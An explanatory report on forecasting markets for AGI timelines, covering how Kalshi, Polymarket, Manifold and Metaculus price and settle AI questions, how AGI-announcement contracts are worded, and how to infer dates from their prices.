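# Forecasting markets on AGI timelines and open-model adoption, and what their prices can tell us

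## What a forecasting market is and where AI questions are traded

A forecasting market, or prediction market, lets people trade contracts that pay out depending on a stated future event. The usual contract pays 1 dollar if the event happens and nothing if it does not, so its price lies between 0 and 1 dollar. People quote that price as a probability, so 14 cents becomes "a 14 per cent chance". Most of the trading is on sport. A small part is on AI, including when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive. AGI means AI that matches people across most cognitive work, though there is no agreed test for it.

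The idea is much older than the platforms. The magazine Asterisk (2026) traces it to the economist Friedrich Hayek, who argued in 1945 that prices combine knowledge scattered among many people better than any central planner could. In 2007, scholars including the Nobel laureates Kenneth Arrow and Daniel Kahneman published a statement supporting prediction markets as an aid to public and private decisions. Google, Microsoft and the CIA all tried small internal markets. Public markets that handle billions of dollars have appeared only in the last few years.

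### How a contract works

*Working with Event Contracts*, from the US exchange Kalshi, explains that a Yes contract is created only together with a No contract, when two people who disagree put up 1 dollar between them. If one pays 60 cents for Yes, the other pays 40 cents for No, and whoever is right receives the whole dollar. Both pay in full at the start, so neither can end up in debt. Either can sell their contract early at its current market price.

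A Yes contract's average pay-out depends on the probability of the event. If the event has a 40 per cent chance of happening, the contract is worth 40 cents on average, since it pays 1 dollar in 40 cases out of 100. Someone who puts the probability at *p* and buys at a price of *c* dollars therefore expects to gain *p* − *c* dollars on each contract.

A trader who puts the chance of some AI milestone by the end of next year at 20 per cent might buy a contract on it for 14 cents. The contract pays $1 if the milestone is reached, so if her estimate is right, she gains 86 cents with probability 0.20 and loses 14 cents with probability 0.80. Her expected profit is 17.2 − 11.2 = 6 cents a contract before fees, or about 43 per cent of what she paid. The trader on the other side might put the chance at only 10 per cent. He pays 86 cents for a No contract that he values at 90 cents, so he expects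 to gain 4 cents. Both expect to profit from the trade, though neither thinks the probability is 14 per cent.

She also has a reason to keep buying while Yes costs less than 20 cents, and her purchases use up the cheap offers and push the price up. The case for reading prices as forecasts is that informed people who think a price is wrong can profit by trading, and their trades correct it. Kalshi's guide concludes that prices "should reflect the true probabilities for different events". That conclusion depends heavily on informed people having money to spare and trading on their beliefs. The guide concedes that some people buy for other reasons, such as hedging. A firm that would lose from an event may buy Yes as insurance and pay more than it thinks the odds justify.

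### Two ways of making a price

Kalshi and Polymarket, a rival that runs on cryptocurrency, both use an order book, which is a list of standing offers to buy and to sell. An invented one for the AI milestone might look like this:

| Offers to buy Yes | Contracts | Offers to sell Yes | Contracts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 cents | 200 | 14 cents | 100 |
| 11 cents | 300 | 15 cents | 150 |
| 9 cents | 500 | 18 cents | 400 |

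The spread is the gap between the best offer to buy and the best offer to sell, here 2 cents. Kalshi calculates it from the combined cost of Yes and No. A trader can immediately buy Yes for 14 cents and No for 88 cents, the latter by matching the 12-cent offer to buy Yes. Together they cost 1.02 dollars, and the excess over 1 dollar is the spread. According to Kalshi's guide, this total ranges from 1.01 dollars to more than 1.50. At 1.50 dollars, the best offers to buy and sell are 50 cents apart, and inferring a single probability from them is close to guesswork. Elsewhere, Kalshi lists fees and uneven trading on the two sides among the reasons the two prices may not sum to exactly 1 dollar.

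Polymarket displays the midpoint of the spread, so the book above would appear as 13 per cent, although nobody can buy or sell at 13 cents. If the spread is wider than 10 cents, the site instead shows the price of the last trade, which may be old on a contract that few people trade.

Suppose someone now buys 250 contracts, 100 at 14 cents and 150 at 15 cents, for a total of $36.50. The cheapest remaining offer is 18 cents, so the midpoint rises from 13 to 15 cents. Liquidity is how much people can trade before the price moves noticeably, and this order book has very little because a $36.50 purchase raised the displayed probability by two percentage points.

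Volume is the total amount traded over a period, and open interest is the number of contracts people still hold that await settlement (the decision on the outcome and the payout). If the 250 contracts are the first trades in this market, both are 250. If the buyer then sells 100 of hers to a newcomer, volume rises to 350 while open interest stays at 250, because the contracts have only changed hands. a16z crypto's *Prediction markets just posted their third straight record-setting week* (2026) makes the same distinction, explaining that open interest grows only when people open new positions faster than old ones resolve.

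Dollar volume can overstate how much money buyers spent. The common measure, notional volume, counts every contract at the 1 dollar it could pay, so the purchase above adds 250 dollars, though the buyer paid 36.50. The gap is wider for cheaper contracts, so notional volume especially overstates the cash spent on unlikely events.

Manifold, a play-money site, makes prices differently. An order book needs somebody on the other side, and an obscure question may have nobody. Manifold relies on an automated market maker, a formula that quotes a price at all times against a pool of contracts. In the simplest version the pool holds *y* Yes contracts and *n* No contracts, the price of Yes is *n* / (*y* + *n*), and each trade has to leave the product *y* × *n* unchanged. A pool of 860 Yes and 140 No gives a price of 0.14. Someone now spends 10 units of play money on Yes:

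- The program turns the 10 units into 10 Yes and 10 No contracts and adds them to the pool, which now holds 870 and 150.
- It hands Yes contracts to the buyer until the product is back at 860 × 140 = 120,400. That leaves about 803 Yes in the pool, and the buyer walks off with about 67.
- The new price is 150 / (803 + 150), or about 0.157.

With a pool ten times as large, the same 10 units would have moved the price only to about 0.142. Whoever funds the pool decides how liquid the question is and bears the loss when better-informed traders take contracts out of it.

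### Four venues

Most published odds on AI come from four sites, which differ in what people stake and who rules on the outcome. The relevant US regulator is the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which oversees derivatives.

| Venue | Stake | Standing in the US | Who settles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kalshi | Dollars | Exchange under the CFTC | Kalshi's staff |
| Polymarket | Dollars, through cryptocurrency | Main site outside the CFTC's oversight; smaller US site under it | Token holders vote on disputes |
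| Manifold | Play money | No exchange licence | Often the question's author |
| Metaculus | Reputation; no trading | Not an exchange | Metaculus's staff |

Kalshi is a "designated contract market", the same status that traditional commodity exchanges hold (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Kalshi's 'chronically online' war room figured out World Cup virality*). Several states dispute that this status covers contracts on sport. Kentucky has sued over what it regards as unlicensed betting, and the CFTC has sued in response to assert federal jurisdiction.

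Polymarket has an international site and a newer US site. Pew Research Center's *Trading volume on prediction markets has soared in recent months* (2026) put April 2026 trading volume at $9 billion on the international site and $1.3 billion on the US site. Americans can reach the international site through a VPN, software that hides their location.

The two exchanges also settle markets differently, as the blog Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* describes. At Kalshi, a staff member reads the resolution criteria (the written rules on what counts as the event) and decides. Polymarket relies on holders of the cryptocurrency UMA, who lock up coins and vote; voters on the losing side forfeit coins to the winners. Each voter therefore wants to side with the majority, and the true answer is the most obvious one for strangers to agree on. Holders also have a financial reason to protect the system's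 reputation, since their coins lose value if traders stop trusting the votes.

This process mostly works. The most notorious exception is a set of contracts, with over 100 million dollars traded, on whether Ukraine's president Volodymyr Zelensky would wear a suit. He wore a jacket that most news organisations declined to call a suit, though some later did, and the voters changed sides several times before settling on No. Another dispute concerned a minerals deal between the United States and Ukraine. According to Astral Codex Ten, holders of Yes pressed for a vote at an hour when they expected Polymarket's staff to be away and few others to be voting. The blog still says the platforms handled disputes about as well as anyone could. Contracts on "AGI" are open to the same kind of dispute, because "AGI" is harder to define than "suit".

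Unlike Kalshi and Polymarket, Manifold lets users write the questions. That is why it has so many questions about AGI, and why many of them attract very few bettors. When AI Impacts surveyed the field in January 2024 for *AI Timeline Prediction Markets*, it knew of two user-made Manifold markets on the year human-level AI will arrive, both with relatively few bettors. At that time, users could buy Manifold's currency, mana, with real money but could not withdraw it, only donate it to charity.

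Metaculus is a forecasting platform without prices. Forecasters submit probabilities or dates, the site scores them once the outcome is known, and a model that gives some forecasters more weight than others combines the entries into a "community prediction". For this report's purposes, Metaculus differs from Manifold because forecasters don't stake money on their predictions and nobody can move a forecast by spending more. AI Impacts nevertheless puts the two on the same page, and journalists often treat them as interchangeable.

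### How large the sector is, and how small AI's part

Pew Research Center counted less than $5 billion of trading on Kalshi and Polymarket in September 2025 and about $24 billion in April 2026. *Prediction markets' trading volume doubled between May and July* (2026), by Pew analyst Radde, put the July figure at $53 billion. Basis Desk's *Prediction Markets Hit Record $123.6B October Volume* (2026) reported $123.6 billion across all platforms for October 2026. The Basis Desk article is a machine-written summary of a report by a16z crypto, part of the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz.

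All of these are notional figures. In cash, traders paid 22.7 billion dollars in October, or about 18 cents a contract. Open interest was 3.1 billion. The average price is probably low partly because of parlays, which are bundles of bets that pay only if every bet wins and so sell cheaply. Gouker (2026), in *What We Learned About Prediction Markets From Robinhood's Q3 Earnings*, put Kalshi's third-quarter volume at about 142 billion dollars, of which about 68 billion involved parlays.

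Sport made up 78 per cent of trading on Kalshi and 82 per cent on Polymarket in July 2026, according to ReadWrite's *Prediction Market Volume* (2026), which also reports that the two venues had about 88 per cent of the trading on nine exchanges in the month to mid-October. By late November, sport and parlays made up about 85 per cent of Kalshi's volume, and finance and economics together made up less than 1 per cent, according to UA.News' *Institutional trading volumes on prediction market platform Kalshi rose 4,124%*, which relays reporting by Fortune. Pew Research Center found that cryptocurrency and politics are the other two large topics on both exchanges. As an example of a big political event, the US midterms drew 2.7 billion dollars in trading over the whole cycle, according to Radde's *How the 2026 Midterms Played Out on Kalshi and Polymarket* (2026).

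Trading volumes for AI alone are hard to find, and the nearest category is science and technology. Bitget's *Prediction Markets*, a blog post from a crypto company and so not a very strong source, puts that category's volume on Polymarket at $117 million in the first quarter of 2026, compared with $10.1 billion for sport. That is about 0.5% of the total for the seven categories it lists. DeFi Rate's *New Report* gives a science and technology volume of $123 million a month for Kalshi and Polymarket combined in 2025. AI volume must be smaller than the volume for the whole category, although some contracts on AI companies may be filed under finance.

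Asterisk's count is the most direct and covers both exchanges from January 2024 to early March 2026. It includes dozens of AI markets, with $25 million in volume on which laboratory would have the top model on a given date. By comparison, Lichtenberg reports that a single Kalshi market on the winner of the 2026 football World Cup had passed $1.2 billion by mid-July.

The AI questions themselves fall into a few kinds:

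- **AGI dates.** Will a company announce AGI, or a system pass some stated test, before a given year? Metaculus asks when the first general AI system will be "devised, tested, and publicly announced".
- **Model releases.** Will a named model come out by a named day?
- **Leaderboard rank.** Whose model will be top on a given date? Kalshi runs a weekly version that it settles by Arena, a site that ranks models by users' votes.
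- **Share of usage.** How much of the traffic on some service will go to a given developer, or to open models (whose trained weights anyone can download and run) as against closed ones (which people can use only through the developer's or a partner's service)?
- **Company events.** Will a laboratory list its shares, and at what value?

Traders put most of their money on questions that settle soon and on a public fact. *Prediction market bets set the tone for Anthropic's much-awaited IPO*, in The Korea Times, reports that by 28 October 2026 Polymarket's contract on the timing of Anthropic's stock-market listing had drawn $6 million, and another on the company's closing market value about $3 million. Including Kalshi's, the listing contracts had drawn tens of millions of dollars, roughly as much as two years of contracts on which laboratory leads. An article in Asterisk is scathing about those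 leaderboard contracts. It argues that a week is too short a horizon to help anyone choosing a supplier or writing a rule, and that AI experts do not consider Arena's votes a credible measure. Its author, a former chief technology officer of Metaculus, now runs a company that sells AI forecasts, so he writes as a competitor, but his complaint about the one-week horizon holds regardless.

Trading is small, but many more people see the prices than set them. Kalshi told Lichtenberg that roughly 75 per cent of its visitors do not trade, and Bloomberg has begun to feed Kalshi's prices into the terminals that financial firms use. In July 2026 OpenAI started to show Kalshi's odds on World Cup matches inside ChatGPT (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI is showing Kalshi's World Cup odds inside ChatGPT*). These readers see a percentage without the order book or the rules behind it.

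### The argument for trusting a price

Someone who quotes a price on an AI milestone as a reliable probability, reached independently of the experts, relies on five premises, usually without stating them:

1. The contract pays on the event that people care about.
2. Enough informed money is behind the price.
3. The price equals the traders' probability.
4. Such probabilities have proved accurate.
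5. They add something to what experts say.

The premises can fail separately. Traders on the Zelensky contracts could correctly predict what he would wear and still lose over the definition of a suit. Similarly, someone could foresee the course of AI but misjudge how a platform will read its own rules. More money or skill would not fix this, because traders use their skill to forecast how the contract will settle.

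Premises 2 and 3 together form the mechanism Kalshi describes, in which better-informed traders correct a wrong price. When Kalshi opened in 2021, it ran weekly contracts on COVID-19, which by Asterisk's count averaged about 8,000 dollars each. One contract, on whether German cases would pass 35,000, stood at 3 per cent a week before the Omicron variant hit, and it resolved Yes. A single miss proves little, because events priced at 3 per cent should sometimes happen. But with so little money to win, an epidemiologist who expected the wave had hardly any reason to trade. Even well-funded traders may pay a price that differs from their own estimate of the probability. In an extreme case given by AI Impacts, people who expect human-level AI to kill everyone have no use for a contract that pays out afterwards.

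Most of the track record of forecasting markets comes from elections, sport and economic data. It applies to AI only to the extent that the contracts are similar in duration, wording and the money involved. If prices on AI milestones had been accurate for many years, it would matter less how those prices were set, by whom and why.

Premise 5 is a separate claim, because a price can be accurate and still add no new information. Asterisk found that US interest-rate contracts made up 85 per cent of the volume in the markets it classed as useful for interpreting news. It judged that these contracts largely duplicate what futures markets and professional economists already provide, though they do so faster. Traders on AGI read the same surveys, company announcements and Metaculus dates as everyone else. If they trade only on those sources, a journalist who cites the market alongside the experts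 is counting the same opinion twice.

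## What an AGI contract pays out on

The price of an AGI contract can be the probability of AGI only if the contract pays when AGI arrives. No contract does exactly that, because nobody can observe AGI directly and platforms have to pay on something they can observe. Some contracts pay when a company announces that it has achieved AGI, some questions settle when a system passes a list of tests, and others depend on somebody's judgement. These choices started to matter in 2026, because the head of Nvidia twice declared that AGI was here, the president of OpenAI came close to doing the same, and very few contracts had a clear reason to pay.

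### Contracts that pay on an announcement

Kalshi's broadest AGI contract covers any company. Solflare, a cryptocurrency wallet, reproduces the rules for its users in *When will any company achieve AGI?* The contract pays if a public or private company "officially announces that it has achieved" AGI after the market opens and before the deadline. The announcement must state explicitly that the company has "achieved, attained, reached, or developed" AGI. "AGI-like", "AGI-level", "near-AGI" and "toward AGI" do not count. Kalshi can verify the outcome from the company, from filings with the US securities regulator, or from listed news organisations, including Reuters and the Financial Times.

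So a company could prove that its system matches people at every kind of mental work, but if it described the system only as "AGI-level", holders of Yes would not be paid. The definition of a company is loose by contrast. Any publicly traded firm qualifies, whatever its size or line of business, and a private one qualifies if two of the listed business news sources have covered its finances or profile. The claim doesn't have to be true, and no outsider has to examine the system. On a plain reading, a small listed firm hoping to lift its share price could settle the contract, even though people quote the contract's price as the odds of AGI. Kalshi might cite the word "officially" to refuse, but the text gives it few other grounds.

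Kalshi's other contract covers only OpenAI and has a one-line rule, given in Solflare's *When will OpenAI achieve AGI?* It pays if "OpenAI announces that they have attained AGI" by the deadline, and OpenAI is the only source used to decide the outcome. The contract doesn't define an announcement or list phrases that don't count as one.

Polymarket's contract is titled "OpenAI announces it has achieved AGI before 2027". According to Struct, a site that displays Polymarket's trades, it pays if "OpenAI or an official representative of the company announces that it has created" an AGI by 31 December 2026, Eastern Time. The primary source is official information from OpenAI or its representative, but "a consensus of credible reporting" also counts. The rule doesn't cover cases where OpenAI's information and the reporting conflict.

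Contracts with these different wordings trade at different prices. In early April 2026 Kalshi's price for an OpenAI announcement of AGI before 2030 was 44 per cent. In June its price for an announcement by any company before 2030 was 71 per cent. Either could be quoted as "Kalshi's odds of AGI before 2030". Some of the gap may come from the two months between them, but much of it is presumably the chance that another company announces AGI when OpenAI has not.

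Polymarket ran a contract with the same wording for 2025. In January of that year OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company was now confident it knew how to build AGI, as Kahn (2026) recalls in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says 'We've achieved AGI.'* Traders evidently did not read the rule as covering a claim to know how to build AGI, since the last trades that Struct shows for the 2025 contract have Yes at 0.1 cents.

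### Questions that settle on tests

Metaculus avoids the word "AGI" in the criteria of its two best-known questions, which date from 2020. One is about the first "weakly general" AI system and the other about the first "general" one. Each lists four tests that a single unified system must pass, so a set of specialised programs joined together would not count.

| Question | Test | Position in late 2026 |
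|---|---|---|
| Weakly general | Reliably pass a Turing test of the kind that would have won the silver Loebner Prize, a contest for text chatbots | Plausible, but needs an accepted test |
| Weakly general | Score 90 per cent on Winograd-style puzzles, which involve working out what an ambiguous word refers to | Very likely met |
| Weakly general | Reach the 75th percentile on the SAT school maths exam from images of the pages, with fewer than ten SAT papers in the training data | Ability met; the training condition is hard to verify |
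| Weakly general | Explore all 24 rooms of the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the screen alone, after less than 100 hours of play | Not clearly shown |
| General | Pass a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, in which judges try hard to expose the machine | Not clearly shown |
| General | Assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4, or something equivalent, from written instructions | Not clearly shown |
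| General | Average 90 per cent on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, with at least 75 per cent in every subject | Average very likely met; the floor is uncertain |
| General | Solve 90 per cent of the interview-level problems in APPS, a programming benchmark, at the first attempt | Likely within reach |

The right-hand column is a judgement, since Metaculus's staff decide. The exam-style tests are the easy part. OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that the company's September 2026 model scored 98 per cent on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level maths problems. A model that can do that will not struggle with a school exam. The limit on training data is harder to check, because developers do not publish what they train on.

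Astra or a similar model could plausibly meet the video game requirement by learning *Montezuma's Revenge* in the time allowed. Astra also did very well on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark that places a system in an unfamiliar game-like environment without instructions, as Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* explains. But somebody still has to run the experiment, and a laboratory has no commercial reason to teach its flagship model a game from 1984.

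Short Turing tests are easier to pass than they sound. Kahn notes that the chatbot Eugene Goostman passed a live competition in 2014 without most of the skills people associate with intelligence. Two hours of hostile questioning is meant to prevent a pass like that. The model car task requires a robot, which has little to do with the office and computer work OpenAI chose for demonstrating Astra.

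A major strength of questions like these is that a company cannot settle them with a press release. But they could stay open long after AI has changed most office jobs if systems still cannot assemble a model Ferrari or play an old video game well enough. A system could also pass all four "weakly general" tests and still fall well short of what most people mean by AGI.

### Markets that rely on a judge

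Manifold's best-known AGI market, "AGI When?", is about the year in which an AI first passes a high-quality, adversarial Turing test. Its description gives a 2002 bet between the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor as a model. Other tests of similar quality can count, so whoever settles the market has to decide whether a given test was good enough. Many smaller Manifold questions leave even more to judgment, because they are only about whether AGI will exist by some year and the question's author decides the answer.

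A sensible judge can ignore a silly press release and waive a test that has gone stale. The trouble is that sensible judges disagree about AGI by a wide margin. Kahn describes two research groups that have tried to pin it down:

- Researchers at Google DeepMind, including Shane Legg, who helped popularise the term, divide intelligence into ten faculties. They suggest that an AI should at least match the median adult on all ten.
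- A team led by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, and including Yoshua Bengio, asks for the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It gave GPT-5, released in August 2025, a score of 57 per cent.

*AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* (Roytburg, 2026) describes a ten-item list from the critic Gary Marcus and the former OpenAI researcher Miles Brundage that includes writing a screenplay worthy of an Oscar. Two Manifold authors could each choose a different one of these standards for markets with the same title, and the markets could settle years apart. Traders would then be forecasting the author's judgment of what counts as AGI as well as the course of AI.

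### Three statements in 2026

In late March the podcaster Lex Fridman asked Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, how long it would take for an AI to do Huang's job. Sherwood News quotes him asking about a system that could "start, grow, and run a successful technology company", which Fridman said had to be worth $1 billion. "I think it's now. I think we've achieved AGI," Huang replied. He then hedged that Fridman had not required the company to last. An AI might make a little app that a few billion people paid 50 cents for, and the business might fold soon afterwards. In the same conversation, Huang put the odds of 100,000 AI agents building Nvidia at zero.

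The price of Polymarket's OpenAI contract reportedly rose from 15 to 30 per cent on this remark. The remark did not count under the contract's rule, because Huang does not speak for OpenAI and was answering a question about a hypothetical start-up. Some buyers may have read the headline but not the criteria, or they may have thought OpenAI would find it easier to use the word once Huang had. A few modest purchases could also have moved the price if the order book was thin. The rise did not last. In the June trades that Struct shows, Yes sold for between 11.5 and 13 cents.

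Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, is a much harder case. On 3 September he briefed reporters on GPT-6 Astra and ended with "Welcome to the AGI era". Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that he personally believes OpenAI has reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra meets the definition. The blog Tech Trenches quotes him as saying "For me personally, I do think we're there." When a reporter asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, Brockman called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to The New Stack's account, as relayed in Siegler's *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (2026).

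Three days later Huang congratulated OpenAI on Astra and wrote on X that "AGI has arrived". This time he did not attach a billion-dollar test or any hedge.

| Contract or question | Huang, March | Brockman, 3 September | Huang, 6 September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kalshi, any company | Probably no: "we" is vague, and a podcast answer is hardly official | Probably no: a personal view and an "era" | No: he credits another company |
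| Kalshi, OpenAI | No: wrong company | Probably no: OpenAI made no formal claim | No: wrong company |
| Polymarket, OpenAI | No: not a representative | Arguable | No: not a representative |
| Metaculus, both questions | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| Manifold, "AGI When?" | No effect | No effect | No effect |

Huang's March remark comes closest to the wording of Kalshi's any-company contract. "We've achieved AGI" has the right verb and noun, and it comes from the head of a listed company. It fails because he almost certainly meant the industry and was accepting Fridman's definition for the sake of the question. To count, the remark would also have to come after Kalshi opened the market. His September post makes a much stronger claim about AI but is further from the contract, because the contract requires a company to announce its own achievement.

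A holder of Yes on Polymarket could make a decent case from Brockman's words. As OpenAI's president, he is surely an official representative, and he was speaking at the company's own launch briefing. Some of the press took him to be claiming that AGI had arrived. The Next Web's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026) cites a Washington Post report that he told journalists Astra qualifies as AGI. If enough outlets reported it that way, the clause about credible reporting becomes relevant.

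However, the rule requires an announcement that OpenAI has created an AGI, and Brockman was careful to give a personal opinion. He was directly invited to make it formal and did not. Blick's *OpenAI spuckt grosse Töne* describes him as evading the question. The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) reports that OpenAI's official account did not use the term, and Business Standard found no formal claim in the launch materials.

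"No" seems the better reading, but the case was close enough that its holders had reason to worry. If someone disputes the outcome, UMA token holders vote on it, as they did in the market on whether Zelensky would wear a suit. OpenAI had still not settled the question by December. On December 1, Altman told an Amazon conference that the company's next models would be the smartest thing humanity knows of, but Business Standard's account, *AI progress 'astonishing', driving 'new renaissance'* (2026), contains no declaration of AGI.

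No reliable record has surfaced of how the AGI contracts traded in the days after Brockman's briefing, and no record at all has surfaced of how Kalshi settled an AGI contract that closed on 1 October. That settlement would have been the first real test of how a platform treats statements like Brockman's.

Share prices are easier to follow. US markets were closed on the Monday after Huang's post. On the Tuesday, Nvidia fell 2 per cent, while SoftBank rose 2 per cent and the data-centre company CoreWeave rose 15 per cent. Nvidia had slipped 0.3 per cent after Huang's remark in March. Gil Luria, an analyst at D.A. Davidson, told Roytburg that the companies that rose after the post were those most exposed to OpenAI. That looks like a reaction to OpenAI having the best model rather than to AGI.

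The economist Basil Halperin argues in the same article that share prices are a poor indicator because they reflect too many things at once. He would instead watch real interest rates, which should rise by roughly a percentage point for each extra point of economic growth that investors expect. Astra barely moved them. Interest rates are a very indirect measure, but bond payouts, unlike those of the AGI contracts, don't depend on whether an executive used a particular word.

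### What the word was worth to OpenAI

A company decides whether to say "AGI" partly for reasons unrelated to its models. The clearest example is OpenAI's agreements with Microsoft, its largest early backer. Kahn traces the first terms to 2019, when Microsoft invested $1 billion and became the preferred partner for selling OpenAI's models up to AGI, but not AGI itself. Reports at the time said OpenAI's nonprofit board would decide when AGI had arrived.

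Microsoft agreed to put in another $10 billion in 2023. The Information reported a year later that the companies had redefined AGI in their contract as technology that could generate at least $100 billion in profits. OpenAI was far short of that in 2025, when it reportedly took in $13 billion of revenue and burned $8 billion in cash. In October 2025 they revised the arrangement again, so that an independent panel of experts would verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI.

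Tech Trenches explains that OpenAI's revenue-sharing payments to Microsoft would have ended once OpenAI was judged to have reached AGI. OpenAI therefore had a financial reason to declare AGI, and Microsoft had one to resist. An amendment of 27 April 2026 removed that condition, and the payments now run through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". At the Astra briefing 129 days later, Brockman told reporters there was "no contractual AGI triggering anymore".

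The 27 April amendment should have changed the value of a contract on an OpenAI announcement, although no model became more capable that day. The direction isn't obvious, because the amendment removed a reason for OpenAI to claim AGI but also meant that a dispute with Microsoft was no longer likely if it did. Traders do not seem to have reacted much. Kalshi's price for an OpenAI announcement before 2027 was 15 per cent in early April, and Polymarket's was around 12 per cent in June. Because the prices come from different platforms and less time remained in June, comparing them can't rule out a modest move in either direction.

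Once the word "AGI" had no contractual consequences, OpenAI was free to use it in marketing, which is how Siegler reads Brockman's remarks. The Next Web's *OpenAI says it has overtaken Anthropic* notes that the Financial Times presented Astra as arriving ahead of a planned stock-market listing. Nvidia's interest is even clearer. It invested $30 billion in OpenAI in February 2026, and Huang's post mentioned that another 400,000 Nvidia chips would come online next. Huang may be right, but Nvidia's interest gave him much the same reason to write the post either way.

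OpenAI also has motives not to say it has built AGI. On the day of Huang's post, it published an essay by its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who called for extreme caution and expected voluntary slowdowns to become common. That gave the company some reason not to announce AGI in the same week. Altman also seems to dislike the term. Hindustan Times' *GPT-6 Astra* reports that days before the launch he called AGI "a very poorly defined term" and, at best, an irrelevant marketing one.

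### From an announcement back to a capability

Suppose a company will have AGI by the deadline with probability *p*, on whatever definition the reader prefers. If it has AGI, it announces the fact with probability *a*. If it does not, it makes the announcement anyway with probability *b*. The chance that the contract pays is then

*a* × *p* + *b* × (1 − *p*).

Take a price of 12 cents, about where Polymarket's contract stood in June, and assume that it equals the chance of an announcement. Solving for *p* gives (0.12 − *b*) / (*a* − *b*), and the answer depends heavily on two numbers that no market supplies:

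| Chance of announcing with AGI (*a*) | Chance of announcing without it (*b*) | Implied chance of AGI (*p*) |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2% | 11% |
| 50% | 10% | 5% |
| 30% | 2% | 36% |

The inputs are invented, but none is absurd. In the first row, the company is candid and the price is close to the probability of AGI. In the second, the company uses the word "AGI" fairly freely, and in the third it avoids the word. To use the price as a forecast of AGI, a reader has to decide which row is closest to the truth, so the forecast depends mostly on the reader's own judgment.

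If Brockman had formally claimed that Astra was AGI, Polymarket's contract would have paid in full, even though the claim went further than the evidence. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as a highly autonomous system that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the 'AGI Era' Has Arrived* notes that the launch materials left out GDPval, OpenAI's own benchmark for such work. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis ran a version of GDPval and found that Astra ranked well below its predecessor. One benchmark can't settle whether Brockman is right, but the contract didn't require anyone to look at these results.

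Announcement contracts have a good practical defence. A statement has a date, a speaker and a text, so traders who disagree about what counts as AGI can usually agree on whether somebody made it. Few people will tie up money for years in a contract on "real" AGI if they expect to lose it in an argument over definitions, and without traders the market has no useful price. Kalshi's list of excluded phrases prevents many of the arguments that a simpler rule would invite. An announcement by a leading laboratory is also some evidence about capability, since the laboratory would face ridicule for an obviously false one.

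Before April 2026, a declaration of AGI by OpenAI would have changed its terms with Microsoft. The announcement therefore mattered in itself, and a Microsoft shareholder might reasonably have used these contracts to insure against it. The April amendment to those terms removed most of that reason for buying them.

This defence explains why platforms write the contracts as they do, but it does much less to justify dropping the word "announces" and reporting the price as the chance of AGI. Brockman's briefing also suggests that announcements are less clear-cut than defenders of the contracts assume, because an executive who wants the publicity of announcing AGI without committing to the claim can choose ambiguous wording.

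A contract that pays out on a single published benchmark, the obvious compromise, also needs careful drafting. On the day Astra launched, ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark, published two scores for the model. Astra scored 62.7 per cent in the standard set-up, which clears the model's memory of its own reasoning after every move, and 99.9 per cent in one that kept that memory. A contract on whether any model would pass 90 per cent in 2026 could have settled either way unless its author had specified the set-up in advance.

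## Working out a date for AGI from a set of prices

One contract gives the chance of an announcement by one deadline. To estimate a date, or the odds for a particular year, a reader needs several contracts that are identical except for their deadlines. Kalshi offers its AGI contracts in sets like this. On 3 April 2026, Solflare showed the OpenAI contracts at 15 per cent for an announcement before 2027, 26 per cent before 2028 and 44 per cent before 2030.

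### Yearly odds and a median

If those prices are probabilities, they overlap, because an announcement in November 2026 would make all three contracts pay. Each price is a point on a cumulative distribution, *F*(*t*), the probability that an announcement has happened by time *t*. The probability of an announcement between two deadlines is the price for the later deadline minus the price for the earlier one.

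| When OpenAI first announces AGI | Working | Probability | Rate per year, if it has not happened yet |
|---|---|---|---|
| April to December 2026 | 15 | 15 points | Nearly 20% |
| 2027 | 26 − 15 | 11 points | 13% |
| 2028–29 | 44 − 26 | 18 points | 13% |
| 2030 or later, or never | 100 − 44 | 56 points | Unknown |

The last column is the chance that OpenAI makes an announcement within a year, given that it has not made one by the start of that year. For 2027, this is 11 of the 85 points that remain after 2026, or about 13 per cent. Over 2028–29 the remaining probability falls from 74 points to 56, so the yearly rate *r* satisfies 74 × (1 − *r*)² = 56, which again gives 13 per cent. The yearly rate for 2026 is higher because its 15 points cover only nine months.

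That higher rate is a bit odd. Traders may have had a reason to expect an announcement in 2026 in particular, or the cheapest contract may have been overpriced. Cumulative prices are also easy to misread. Someone who remembers the table's 26 per cent as the odds for 2027 alone has more than doubled them.

The median is the date by which the probability reaches 50 per cent. The Kalshi contracts run only to the end of 2029, when the probability that OpenAI will have announced AGI is 44 per cent, so estimating a median requires an assumption about later years. If the remaining 56 points keep shrinking by 13 per cent a year, they pass 50 in late October 2030 and reach about 49 by the end of that year. If the rate drops to 5 per cent after 2029, the median moves to early 2032. There may also be no median, because the 56 points include the possibility that OpenAI never announces AGI, and the prices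 do not separate that from a later announcement. A claim that Kalshi traders expect the announcement in 2030 would therefore depend on the 13 per cent assumption as much as on the traders' views.

Kalshi's contracts on an announcement by any company have the opposite problem. On 8 June 2026 Solflare showed them at 64 per cent before 2029, 71 before 2030 and 73 before 2031. The probability is already above 50 per cent at the earliest deadline, so the prices imply only that the median falls in 2028 or earlier.

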